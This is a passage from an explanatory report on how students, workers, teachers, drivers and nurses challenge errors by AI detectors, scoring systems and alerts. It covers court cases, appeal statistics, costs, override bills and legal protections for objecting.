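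| 1. Explanations or sources that are quick to check | Fairly good, from several experiments, but other explanations did not help |
| 2. Recording a judgement first, or a forced pause | Mixed, with a partial benefit in one experiment and none in a later one |
| 3. Short texts, especially on a tool's specific weaknesses | Mixed, with two successes and a small study that found no clear benefit |
| 4. A practical workshop | Weak, from one study of pupils without random assignment |
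| **More disagreement in general** | |
| 1. Making it less work to reject an output | Good, from a large randomised experiment that found no gain in accuracy |
| 2. Giving reviewers more time | Weak, from correlations in two studies |

Written reasons for every decision, blind second reviews and caseload limits have only indirect support, so they don't yet belong in either group. Planting errors is mainly a way to measure review, and an employer or school could use it to test whether any of the other remedies works with its own staff.

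## What happens when students and workers appeal

If a supervisor or teacher lets an algorithm's error stand, the affected person can still appeal, first inside the institution and then perhaps in court. Court rulings show in detail why some appeals succeed, although few people get that far.

### Newby v Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. That November he submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin's detector. According to Newsday, the professor also wrote that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student.

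According to the judge's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), Newby denied the accusation and sent the university's academic integrity officer the results from two other detectors, which had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. On 3 December the officer told him that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to consider the file and make its own decision, but the system apparently "defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again. He advised Newby to object again. Newby appealed on 5 December, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and thought the evidence met their standards.

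Newby sued in July 2025 and won on 28 January 2026. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. A judge asks only whether the university acted without a sound basis in fact, and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Marber ruled against Adelphi on both questions, for four reasons:

- The finding depended on the professor's report, and his email undermined it.
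- Adelphi's student bill of rights promised an adviser of the student's choice, and Newby did not get one.
- Adelphi's code promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but the officer had not considered the two other detectors' results.
- The officer who made the decision also heard the appeal, which made the promised right of appeal worthless.

Marber annulled Adelphi's finding because it lacked a basis and the procedure was unfair. She did not rule that AI detectors are unreliable or that universities may not use them. She also did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI to cheat.

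Her first reason is the most open to dispute. The email was mainly about procedure, and the professor never plainly withdrew his accusation, so another judge might have given the email less weight. The other three reasons are easier to apply to other cases, but they rest on promises in Adelphi's own rulebook, and a private university that promised less would have broken fewer rules. Adelphi could also appoint a second officer, allow advisers, read whatever students submit, and still reach the same finding from the same detector score. The New York Supreme Court is a trial court despite its name, so other judges need not follow the decision.

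The evidence the officer ignored was not strong in itself, since a score of 0% from one detector deserves no more automatic trust than a score of 100% from another. But it illustrates the predictive multiplicity that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, in which different models give different predictions for the same person. If three tools give scores of 100%, 0% and 0%, the accusation depends heavily on which tool the professor happened to use.

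### Student cases in Michigan and Dubai

A University of Michigan student is suing the school over accusations that she used AI. According to CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school*, her complaint says that an instructor accused her three times in one term. He relied on her writing style and on "AI comparison" outputs made from her own outlines and content, rather than on a commercial detector. If the complaint is accurate, the comparison was almost worthless as evidence, because a chatbot given a student's outline will probably produce something like her essay whether or not she wrote it herself.

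The student has obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalised anxiety disorder. She argues that the instructor mistook traits linked to these conditions, such as a formal tone and meticulous structure, for signs of AI. The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* reported further allegations that the instructor had posted online about being "inclined to see AI everywhere" and that he kept control of her grades and remedial work after accusing her.

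In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the accused student could proceed with her disability discrimination claims (Dorsey, 2026). The ruling lets her try to prove those claims but doesn't establish that the accusation was false. Unlike Newby's argument, hers doesn't depend on what a university's rulebook promises, because disability law applies regardless. But fewer people can make it, since a student with no disability could face the same accusation on the same evidence and have no such claim.

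Dubai's highest court, the Court of Cassation, reached the opposite result from Newby's case in a dispute over a master's thesis in law. Gulf News reported that the university accused the student in December 2023 and later dismissed him, after an investigator concluded that AI had generated parts of the thesis. He argued that detection software was too unreliable to prove misconduct. An expert appointed by the court of appeal then found that the thesis cited judgments that did not exist or that the student had presented wrongly. On 29 October 2026 the Court of Cassation upheld the dismissal, because doubts about detectors did not invalidate this other evidence.

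The Dubai student may well have been right about detectors, but his criticism could answer only the part of the case that relied on one. He was also accused of inventing a judgment, which is misconduct in a law thesis whether a person or a chatbot does it, and anyone with a law library can check whether a judgment exists. Newby's professor relied on a detector score and an impression of the essay's voice, which an outsider could not check in the same way. A university that wants its findings to survive an appeal should look for evidence that outsiders can check before it accuses anyone.

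### Tests that people marked again

An appeal against a mark can be much simpler than a lawsuit, because someone can mark the work again. In the 2023–24 school year, Texas began using a computer to score most written answers on its state tests, with people scoring about a quarter of them. In 2024 the Dallas school district asked for about 4,600 tests to be rescored, and about 2,000 of them, or 44%, got higher scores.

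The share of rescored tests whose scores rose is not the computer's error rate. Texas charges $50 for each rescoring that does not raise the score, so the roughly 2,600 tests that did not improve would have cost the district about $130,000. That fee gives a district good reason to submit only the tests that look wrong. Human markers also disagree with one another, so some scores would have risen even if a person had marked the tests first. To measure the computer's error rate, the state would have to rescore a random sample and count the scores that fell as well as those that rose.

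Massachusetts discovered a scoring fault in 2025 without any formal appeal. A third-grade teacher in Lowell read her pupils' essays, saw that the preliminary scores made no sense, and told her school. The state then found that its contractor's AI had wrongly scored about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, or about 0.2%, and corrected the scores. A family looking at one child's result would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

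The contractor already had people read about one in ten of the essays a second time. If it chose those essays at random, the readers should have seen about 140 of the faulty scores, but it was a teacher who reported the problem. She knew what her pupils could do and had several of their essays, so she could see that a score was wrong and that it was not an isolated mistake.

Individual appeals achieved almost nothing against the algorithm that set England's exam grades in 2020. The algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended. Only schools could appeal, and only on narrow grounds, such as the use of wrong data. Two days after the results came out, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Two days later, following nationwide protests, the government gave students their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

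The protests helped students who would never have appealed. They also raised the grades of students whose teachers had been too generous, which carefully reviewing each case would not have done.

### Teachers who challenged their performance scores

Houston teachers sued over a scoring system in 2014. In May 2017, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The two sides settled that October, before the trial, so the claim was never decided. The case is sometimes remembered as a bigger victory than it was. The University of Melbourne, for example, writes that the teachers successfully argued that the system breached their right to due process.

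The ruling still matters for anyone a public employer judges by a secret score. The US Constitution requires a public school district to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a teacher's protected job. The judge reasoned that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a mistyped number to a fault in the code, and that the teachers had no way to check. He did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets. He concluded that if the company was entitled to keep them, the district should stop basing such serious decisions on scores nobody could verify.

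The case also showed that a Houston teacher who proved a mistake in the data might still not have had their score corrected. The system compared teachers with one another, so the district had told them that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the whole analysis. That would be expensive and might change everybody else's score. In the settlement, the district agreed not to use the scores to end a teacher's contract as long as the teacher could not verify them. It also paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees.

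Sheri Lederman, who taught fourth grade on Long Island, successfully challenged her own rating in *Lederman v King* in 2016. New York State rated her partly on how much her pupils' test results had improved compared with those of similar pupils. She scored 14 out of 20 one year and 1 out of 20 the next, although her pupils did about equally well in both years. The judge called the second rating arbitrary and capricious, and cancelled it.

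Few teachers could assemble the evidence Lederman had. Her husband, a lawyer, represented her, and several academic experts gave statements supporting her case. The judge accepted that such scores could be biased against teachers whose pupils were already doing very well or very badly, and that scores were less stable for small classes. He also objected to a curve that put fixed percentages of teachers into each category, however much their pupils had learned. The state never explained the fall in her score from 14 to 1. But it had already changed its rules, so the judge did not rule on the system. He cancelled only Lederman's rating, and other teachers with equally odd scores kept theirs.

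### Drivers and job applicants in court

Ride-hailing drivers have gone to court over whether a company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having staff approve what its software recommends. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had made those decisions. The city's court of appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how qualified they were.

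Article 22 therefore still applied to the decisions even though a reviewer had approved them, and the company had to prove that its review was real. The court took a similar view of some systems at Ola, a rival company, including one that estimated how likely drivers were to commit fraud. It also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified refusing the drivers an explanation.

The drivers won the ruling but did not get their information promptly. In October 2023, another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling in two drivers' cases. Few workers could keep a case going long enough to collect such a penalty.

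Job applicants have an even harder time, because they rarely learn why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

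Workday argued that it was not the employer, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's main claims to go ahead on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by giving it the job of screening applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

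The agent theory could help applicants a great deal, since one case against a supplier might cover hundreds of employers. It would also let Mobley's lawyers compare results across many applicants, whereas a single rejected applicant has only a few emails and their arrival times as evidence.

### How often deactivated drivers win

No source gives the overall share of deactivated drivers who appeal or the overall share of appeals that succeed. The available figures cover different groups of drivers, and the share who won ranges from almost none to almost all.

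In October 2025 a civil rights organisation published an analysis of nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, had collected from deactivated drivers. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reported that nearly all of the drivers had tried to appeal. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still deactivated. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* reported that the same was true of 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft.

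The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds and which helps run Uber's appeals panel, told Khafagy that it had got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in the previous year. It said this was 90% of the cases it had opened.

| Drivers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| 154 surveyed drivers who appealed to Uber in New York | 95% still deactivated |
| 86 surveyed drivers who appealed to Lyft in New York | 98% still deactivated |
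| Cases opened by the Independent Drivers Guild in New York | 90% reinstated |
| Drivers with union representation in Seattle, 2021–23 | 80% reinstated |

Both sets of New York figures could be accurate. A driver who won an appeal and went back to work has little reason to answer a survey for deactivated drivers, so the survey would miss many successful appeals. The guild counts only the cases it opened, and these may include many that are easy to resolve, such as deactivations over an expired insurance card. Each organisation also has an interest in what the figures show, because the Alliance was campaigning for a new law on deactivations that the guild opposed.

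From July 2021 to January 2023, rideshare drivers in Seattle could challenge deactivations at a centre created by a city ordinance. A University of Washington study, summarised by the union-backed news site The Stand (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*), found that drivers of colour were more likely than white drivers to lose access over problems that could be resolved, and more likely to get it back when someone represented them. This suggests that representation helps, though the centre may also have attracted drivers with good cases.

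Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed platform workers in the United States, including 40 who had been deactivated. Nearly half of the 40 were later cleared of wrongdoing, which Human Rights Watch took as a sign that many deactivations are mistaken. That is fewer than 20 people, too few for a reliable rate, but it suggests that mistakes are not very rare.

Human review does not always help drivers who appeal. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a Chicago driver whose account Uber closed because it thought her temporary licence was fake. Uber's representatives told her an AI system had flagged the licence. Uber rejected her appeal. A few days after a television station asked about the case, Uber restored her account and paid her an estimate of what she had lost in three months.

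Uber insisted that a person, not AI, had made the mistake. If so, a human reviewer examined a genuine document and still got it wrong. It took a reporter to get the company to look properly at what the driver had already sent.

New York City tried to give drivers a stronger right to object. A law it adopted in January 2026 would have required 14 days' notice before most deactivations, according to CNA's *Uber, Lyft win court block on NYC law*. A federal judge suspended the law on 21 July, a week before it was to take effect. Legal Newsline's *NYC blocked from looking over Uber's, Lyft's shoulders* reported that he criticised the city for not showing how many deactivations were wrongful, and for ignoring the safety of passengers who depend on the quick removal of dangerous drivers. By September, unions had asked an appeals court to lift the suspension, Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back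 Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reported.

The judge's point about passengers is fair, although the law made an exception for egregious misconduct. His other criticism puts the city in a difficult position, because the companies hold most of the records that would show which deactivations were wrong. Public records may not help either. Knowles and Green found that alleged fraud or false documents accounted for just under 20% of Chicago's registered deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in early 2026, but the data did not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones.

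### Errors that nobody appeals

Even a complete count of appeals would not show how many mistakes an institution makes. In a hypothetical example, two warehouses each issue 1,000 warnings a year, and every successful appeal corrects a warning that was wrong.

| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong warnings | 200 | 20 |
| Appeals | 20 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 20 |
| Success rate | 90% | 20% |
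| Wrong warnings left in place | 182 | 0 |

Warehouse A upholds 90% of appeals, but 182 of its workers have an undeserved warning on file. Perhaps only workers with overwhelming proof think an appeal there is worth the trouble, which would push up the success rate. Warehouse B rejects 80% of appeals but has corrected every mistake. Its workers appeal freely, even when they have a weak case.

A low number of appeals is also hard to interpret. Students in the grading trials by Heinrich and colleagues asked for a new mark on 1.4% of answers, which might mean that they were satisfied or that they feared a lower mark. Measures of error can also differ widely depending on which work is counted. The Dallas figure comes from tests that somebody chose to challenge, while the Massachusetts figure comes from all the essays in the state.

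An institution can learn more by checking decisions that nobody contested. If warehouse A investigated a random 50 of its 980 unappealed warnings, it would expect to find about nine wrong ones, enough to show that its appeals were missing a serious problem.

### What 168 legal cases show about where claims fail

Stewart examined 168 cases from 19 jurisdictions between 2012 and 2025 to find the point at which legal challenges fail. The cases cover employment, credit, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Stewart recorded how each case ended and whether the claimant obtained evidence about how the system worked, such as its data and outputs.

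| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Claimants who obtained at least some evidence succeeded in 93% of resolved cases. Those without any won one case in 11. In that case, California's unemployment agency had locked many people out of their benefits over suspected fraud, and it reversed course after a public outcry and pressure from legislators rather than an argument in court. Individual challenges could not resolve this dispute or the one over England's exam grades, but political pressure did.

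Explanations seemed to make no difference. Among claimants with evidence, the success rate was between 92% and 94% whether the institution had given a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four claimants with a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. This is a very small sample, but the result fits the argument that knowing the reasons for a decision doesn't enable someone to show that it was wrong.

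The gap between 93% and 9% surely exaggerates how much access to evidence would help an ordinary claimant. Stewart accepts that lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, that judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong, and that claimants may drop a case when the evidence goes against them. The sample also includes actions by regulators, who tend to publicise their successes, and any settlement of $50,000 or more counts as a success.

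Stewart's classification of the cases creates another problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted a claimant who could make a specific, testable claim about the system as having partial access, and one whose claim remained general as having none. The measure of access therefore partly reflects how good the claim was to begin with. In addition, one person classified all the cases.

The six claims that failed despite full access were all against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to the American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and treats them as proof that evidence is not enough when the law gives claimants no grounds to win. But courts dismissed these cases before the claimants could demand internal records, so it is odd to say they had full access. The general point holds without them, since the Californian warehouse worker could obtain perfect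 records of the jammed belt and still lose because an at-will employer needed no reason for the dismissal.

The main obstacle was a lack of evidence in about three-quarters of the 168 lawsuits surveyed, and not knowing the reason for the decision in only 7%. The survey doesn't measure how hard it is to take the first step of an objection, learning that software played a part, because people who never learn about the software don't sue over it.

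The Houston teachers got around the lack of evidence by making it the basis of their claim. They could do this because the Constitution binds public school districts. Workers at a private warehouse that kept its scores secret could not make the same argument and would have to rely on employment law, data protection law or a union contract.

### The cost of appealing

Newby cleared his record, but his family spent a six-figure sum on lawyers to overturn the finding, his mother told Newsday. The immediate penalty was a workshop. They sued because a second violation could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby also asked the court to make Adelphi repay his tuition, fees and related costs, which Marber did not grant.

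Hardly anyone would sue on financial grounds. If a case costs $100,000, the student has an even chance of winning, and the court will not award costs, suing makes sense only if a clean record is worth more than $200,000 to the family. Most students, even innocent ones, would attend the workshop instead, and another accusation during their degree could then bring a much more serious penalty.

Losing an appeal can add to a student's costs. The Dubai court ordered the dismissed student to pay legal costs and 2,000 dirhams (about $545) in lawyers' fees, and kept the deposit he had paid to appeal. His case had taken almost three years from the first accusation, while Newby's took 14 months, more than a quarter of the length of a four-year degree.

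The Michigan student also has to give up her privacy to sue. She asked to use a pseudonym, arguing that a public link between her name, the cheating allegation and her mental health would harm her even if she won. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported that the judge refused in July 2026 because court proceedings are presumed to be public and many people have to reveal sensitive information when they sue. A student who sues to protect her reputation may therefore make the accusation much better known.

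Pursuing one route can also block another. According to CBS News, her complaint says that the university paused her internal appeal when she took her case to the federal education department. The department dismissed that case nine days later.

For a driver, the main cost is usually lost income. The Chicago driver told Knowles and Green that she had been unable to make her car payments for months. A driver who needs fares to pay the rent will probably look for other work instead of waiting for a hearing, and a successful appeal six months later may come too late to help.

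Objecting through a tribunal can be cheaper than filing a lawsuit. Australian drivers can bring unfair deactivation claims to the country's employment tribunal. Motro and Setter described a driver whom Uber deactivated in April 2025 after an alleged fight with passengers, though he said he had been assaulted. Uber restored his account after he filed a claim, and he went back to driving. California voters approved a law that promises drivers an appeals process. Wallace (2026) reported in *USA* that a drivers' organisation sued Uber in April 2026 for allegedly failing to provide one.

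Proper hearings are expensive. New York City's budget office estimated that handling about 2,000 deactivation claims a year would take 170 staff, 105 of them lawyers, and cost $23 million, according to Legal Newsline. That is $11,500 a claim, more than a thousand times the $5 to $10 for a credit report dispute that Stewart used for comparison. Investigating a disputed assault will always cost more than correcting an address. But many mistakes can be fixed without lawyers. Adelphi could have asked a second member of staff to read Newby's file, and Uber could have checked the Chicago driver's licence with the state that issued it.

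## Whether people can object without being punished or silenced

People may keep quiet about a wrong output even when an appeal would do them no harm. Critics who see a threat to free speech often make three claims together: that employers and schools punish people who object, that monitoring makes people keep objections to themselves, and that people who habitually defer end up with no view of their own to express. Each claim needs its own evidence, since an employer could punish objectors without monitoring anyone, and workers could stay silent at a firm that has never punished anyone.

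### Nurses under pressure to follow alerts

Some of the clearest accounts of pressure on reviewers come from hospitals. Adam Hart was working as a nurse in a Nevada emergency department when software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to give her intravenous fluids. Hart had noticed that she had a dialysis catheter, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor overheard them and changed the treatment.

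Scientific American reported that the new treatment was a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reported a slow infusion of fluids. In both accounts, Hart's supervisor dismissed his objection, and it succeeded only when a doctor intervened. Neither reports that the hospital punished Hart.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, drew a patient's blood in response to a sepsis alert that she thought was wrong. The test came back negative. She said that overriding the alert required a doctor's approval and that she could face discipline if she was mistaken, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. UC Davis replied that the protocol was only a recommendation, and that it disciplined nurses only for overrides that were "blatantly against standards of care".

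Both accounts could be true. A nurse who has to guess whether a manager will later call her decision blatantly wrong may comply even if the hospital has never disciplined anyone for an override. The negative test doesn't show that the alert was unreasonable, since doctors test for sepsis knowing that many patients won't have it. But Beebe expected that she, rather than the hospital, would be blamed for a wrong override, while the patient bore the burden of an unnecessary test.

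Surveys suggest fear of objecting is common. Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. In the same poll, 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

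The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in 2024. Among nurses in facilities that score patients' risks or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. The survey's percentages are rough because the poll is small and the union campaigns against these tools. They also show what nurses fear or can do, not how many nurses hospitals have punished.

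Uncertainty about blame adds to the pressure not to object. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, report that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes. A nurse could be blamed for following a wrong alert or for overriding a correct one. Following the alert is probably easier to defend, because the hospital chose the tool.

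### Bills that would protect an override

In October 2025, two U.S. senators introduced the *Right to Override Act*, which would forbid health care employers from punishing a professional for overriding an AI output within the scope of their practice. Punishment would include dismissal, a worse schedule, a poor review, a lost promotion and a retaliatory investigation. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, and ten times as much for repeat violations.

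The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional overrides the software. This would protect a nurse whose manager holds frequent overrides against her, but it would also make it harder for a hospital to identify a clinician whose overrides are poor, as the hiring managers' were in Hoffman and colleagues' study. The bill makes exceptions for legal cases, such as malpractice claims, and lets hospitals keep studying how well the AI performs.

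California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2575, in 2026. An analysis by the California Legislature says it would have authorised workers who provide direct patient care to override AI outputs, and banned retaliation "based solely on" an override or on following the AI. It would also have stopped the companies that build or use these systems from defending themselves by arguing that a clinician failed to override the AI. That would have removed one way of making the clinician a moral crumple zone. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill's author argued that employers force health workers to use these tools and that workers should not be liable for the AI's errors.

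A coalition of hospitals, doctors and insurers objected that AB 2575 would let staff override potentially life-saving advice without review. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition argued that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. The risk to patients is real, but the word "solely" in the bill weakens the argument about liability, because a hospital could have said that it disciplined a nurse for a careless examination rather than for the override that followed. A hospital could also have used that explanation to hide that it was punishing someone for objecting.

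The governor vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection is serious because somebody has to decide whether an override was reasonable. A panel of clinicians could advise the Commissioner, though that would make complaints slower and more expensive.

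From January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians use independent judgement when AI informs care. But no law will specifically protect a nurse who uses that judgement to reject an AI's output. The ban on retaliation in California's SB 947 covers people who use their rights under that law, and Europe's Platform Work Directive protects only platforms' oversight staff. An older Californian law does protect health workers who complain about the quality of care, and a nurse could argue that rejecting the output was such a complaint.

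Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions welcomed the session overall, having won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. The president of the California Labor Federation said there was still work to do on AI in health care and on human oversight.

### Garcetti and the public school teacher

A 2006 Supreme Court decision makes it unlikely that the First Amendment protects American public school teachers, who are government employees, when they object to an AI grade. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had written a memo warning that a sheriff's deputy had made false statements to get a search warrant, and said his superiors then retaliated against him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, the Court held, five to four, that public employees who make statements "pursuant to their official duties"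 are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them from discipline for those statements.

A teacher who emails the principal to say that the software has marked an essay wrongly is almost certainly doing her job, which makes her complaint less likely to be protected than if she made it in a letter to the local newspaper. A court would still weigh her interest in publishing the letter against the school's interest in running smoothly. Justice John Paul Stevens, in a dissent, called it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors.

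In 1989 a federal appeals court held in *Parate v Isibor* that a public university could not force a professor to personally change a student's grade, but could change it itself. In 2001 another appeals court held in *Brown v Armenti* that a professor had no First Amendment right to grade as he chose. Neither case involved AI, but under these rulings a university could probably enter the software's mark over a professor's objection, and the professor might at most keep the right not to sign it.

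Professors have somewhat more protection for what they teach and write. In *Garcetti*, the Court left open whether its rule covers "speech related to scholarship or teaching" (quoted in James G. Martin Center, 2026). Since then, seven federal appeals courts have declined to apply the rule to classroom teaching and academic writing at public universities, according to Florida State University. In December 2025, for example, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the University of Washington had violated a professor's rights over a provocative statement (Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, *Two Prominent Cases on Employee First Amendment Rights*).

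This exception may not cover an objection to the university's own software. Courts distinguish teaching and scholarship from administration, and one of the seven treated a professor's complaints about a research grant as administrative. A professor who criticises AI detectors in an article is therefore better protected than one who raises the same criticism with the committee that buys them.

Schoolteachers can't count on the exception. The Fourth Circuit, which is on Florida State's list, applied *Garcetti* to Polk, a Maryland teacher who would not sign a form affirming her district's pronoun policy. The Daily Signal's opinion piece *4th Circuit Ducked the Real Question in Pronoun Case* (2026) urged the Supreme Court to take her case and argued that a case about a prosecutor's memo is a poor model for cases about a teacher's conscience. A district that made teachers certify AI grades as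 their own could face a similar dispute.

### Academic freedom as a professional rule

The First Amendment does not bind private universities, and even at public ones academic freedom often depends on the university's handbook or a union contract. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which has long set standards for academic freedom, wants faculty to use both. The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) warns that "uncritical adoption" of AI threatens academic jobs and working conditions. When the AAUP released the report, it said administrations were signing lucrative technology contracts without meaningful faculty consultation (AAUP's *New Report Calls for Faculty Control in AI Decisions*).

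The AAUP's report draws on a survey of about 500 of its members (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, *Faculty Demand Voice in AI Decisions*). Respondents cited threats to academic freedom and surveillance among their main concerns, and 76% reported less enthusiasm for their jobs (Insight Into Academia, *AAUP Report Urges Faculty Oversight in AI Adoption Across Higher Education*). Because the AAUP campaigns on the issue, its members may be more worried than other faculty. Their worry about academic freedom also isn't evidence that a university has punished anyone.

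The largest American professional body for college writing teachers passed a resolution on refusing AI, according to AcademicJobs' *Writing Faculty Push for the Right to Refuse AI in Teaching*. A resolution can help a professor argue that refusal is a respectable professional choice, but it doesn't bind the university unless it is written into a handbook or contract.

### Objecting alone and objecting together

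In American private firms, the main safeguard is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. If three packers tell their manager that the software ignores stoppages, the firm cannot legally punish them for it. The Act usually doesn't protect a packer who complains only about their own warning.

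The National Labor Relations Act also protects a lone worker who speaks for others or tries to get them to act. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that it protects a lone worker who invokes a right in a union contract, too. A packer with a complaint about the software would therefore be wise to talk to colleagues first. This works much better for faults that affect a whole line, such as a jammed belt, than for a mistake in one person's file.

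The Act does not cover supervisors or public employees. The warehouse supervisor could be fired for rejecting a false warning and have no claim under the Act in most circumstances, even if every packer on the line supported the supervisor. Teachers in public schools depend on their state's labour law and their contract.

### Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 10 protects freedom of expression in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to workplaces. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin home for the elderly, repeatedly told her managers that staff shortages were endangering patients. She then filed a criminal complaint, and her employer dismissed her. In 2011 the Court held that Germany had violated Article 10 because its courts had let the dismissal stand.

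In such cases, the Court weighs factors including the public interest in the information, the evidence for it, the employee's motive, the harm to the employer and the severity of the penalty. It also considers whether the employee first raised the matter inside the organisation, so Heinisch's complaints to her managers helped her case. Under *Garcetti*, by contrast, a memo to a superior is the kind of speech that loses protection.

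Article 10 offers slower and less certain protection than this comparison suggests. It binds states, not employers, so a worker has to go through the national courts before complaining to the European Court of Human Rights that the state failed to protect them. Heinisch lost her job in 2005 and won her case there six years later. The Court is also more likely to see a public interest in danger to patients than in one wrong essay mark. EU law protects workers who report breaches of certain rules, including data protection rules, but a productivity score can be wrong without breaching any of them.

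### Monitoring in schools and hospitals

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of them were non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. The software flagged photography students' work as possible nudity, and a student helping a friend with a college essay set off an alert because the essay contained the words "mental health".

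Current and former students sued the Lawrence district in 2025, arguing that the scanning was an unconstitutional search and restricted their speech. Districts that use such software say it has helped them reach students who were considering suicide. A school might reasonably accept many false alerts to prevent one death, but a false alert also harms students who hear about it and censor what they write.

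In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, 58% of students whose schools monitored them agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of the monitoring. Agreeing with a statement is easy, so the figure may overstate how much students hold back. But there is some evidence that people change their behaviour when they are watched. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Neither study measured complaints about grades, but a student who drafts a complaint in a school account knows that the school may read it.

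In a Black Book poll, 65% of nurses felt that at least one AI system watched or tracked them, and 52% had changed the timing of their records or the order of care to avoid being flagged. A third were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that almost caused harm. TechTarget's figures are based on self-reports from 202 nurses. If they are even roughly right, monitoring is suppressing some of the reports from which a hospital would learn that its tools are failing.

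### Software that tracks or penalises union activity

Employers have also used data to watch for unions. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, the grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores by their risk of unionising, using factors such as staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. The report did not show that these store-level scores had silenced any particular worker, but a firm could use them to decide where to send managers or lawyers before anyone has objected. Khan and Bernhardt list the profiling of union organisers among the harms that American workers and researchers increasingly report.

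American law forbids employers to spy on protected group activity. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful if it would tend to discourage such activity. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025, so workers must rely on the older rules.

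An employer can penalise collective action without knowing who took part. In the Bologna case about Deliveroo's ranking, riders booked their sessions at one of three times on Mondays. Those with the best scores booked first, and the last group often found few good sessions left. A rider's score depended on working at busy times and on reliability, which fell if the rider missed a session or cancelled less than 24 hours before it.

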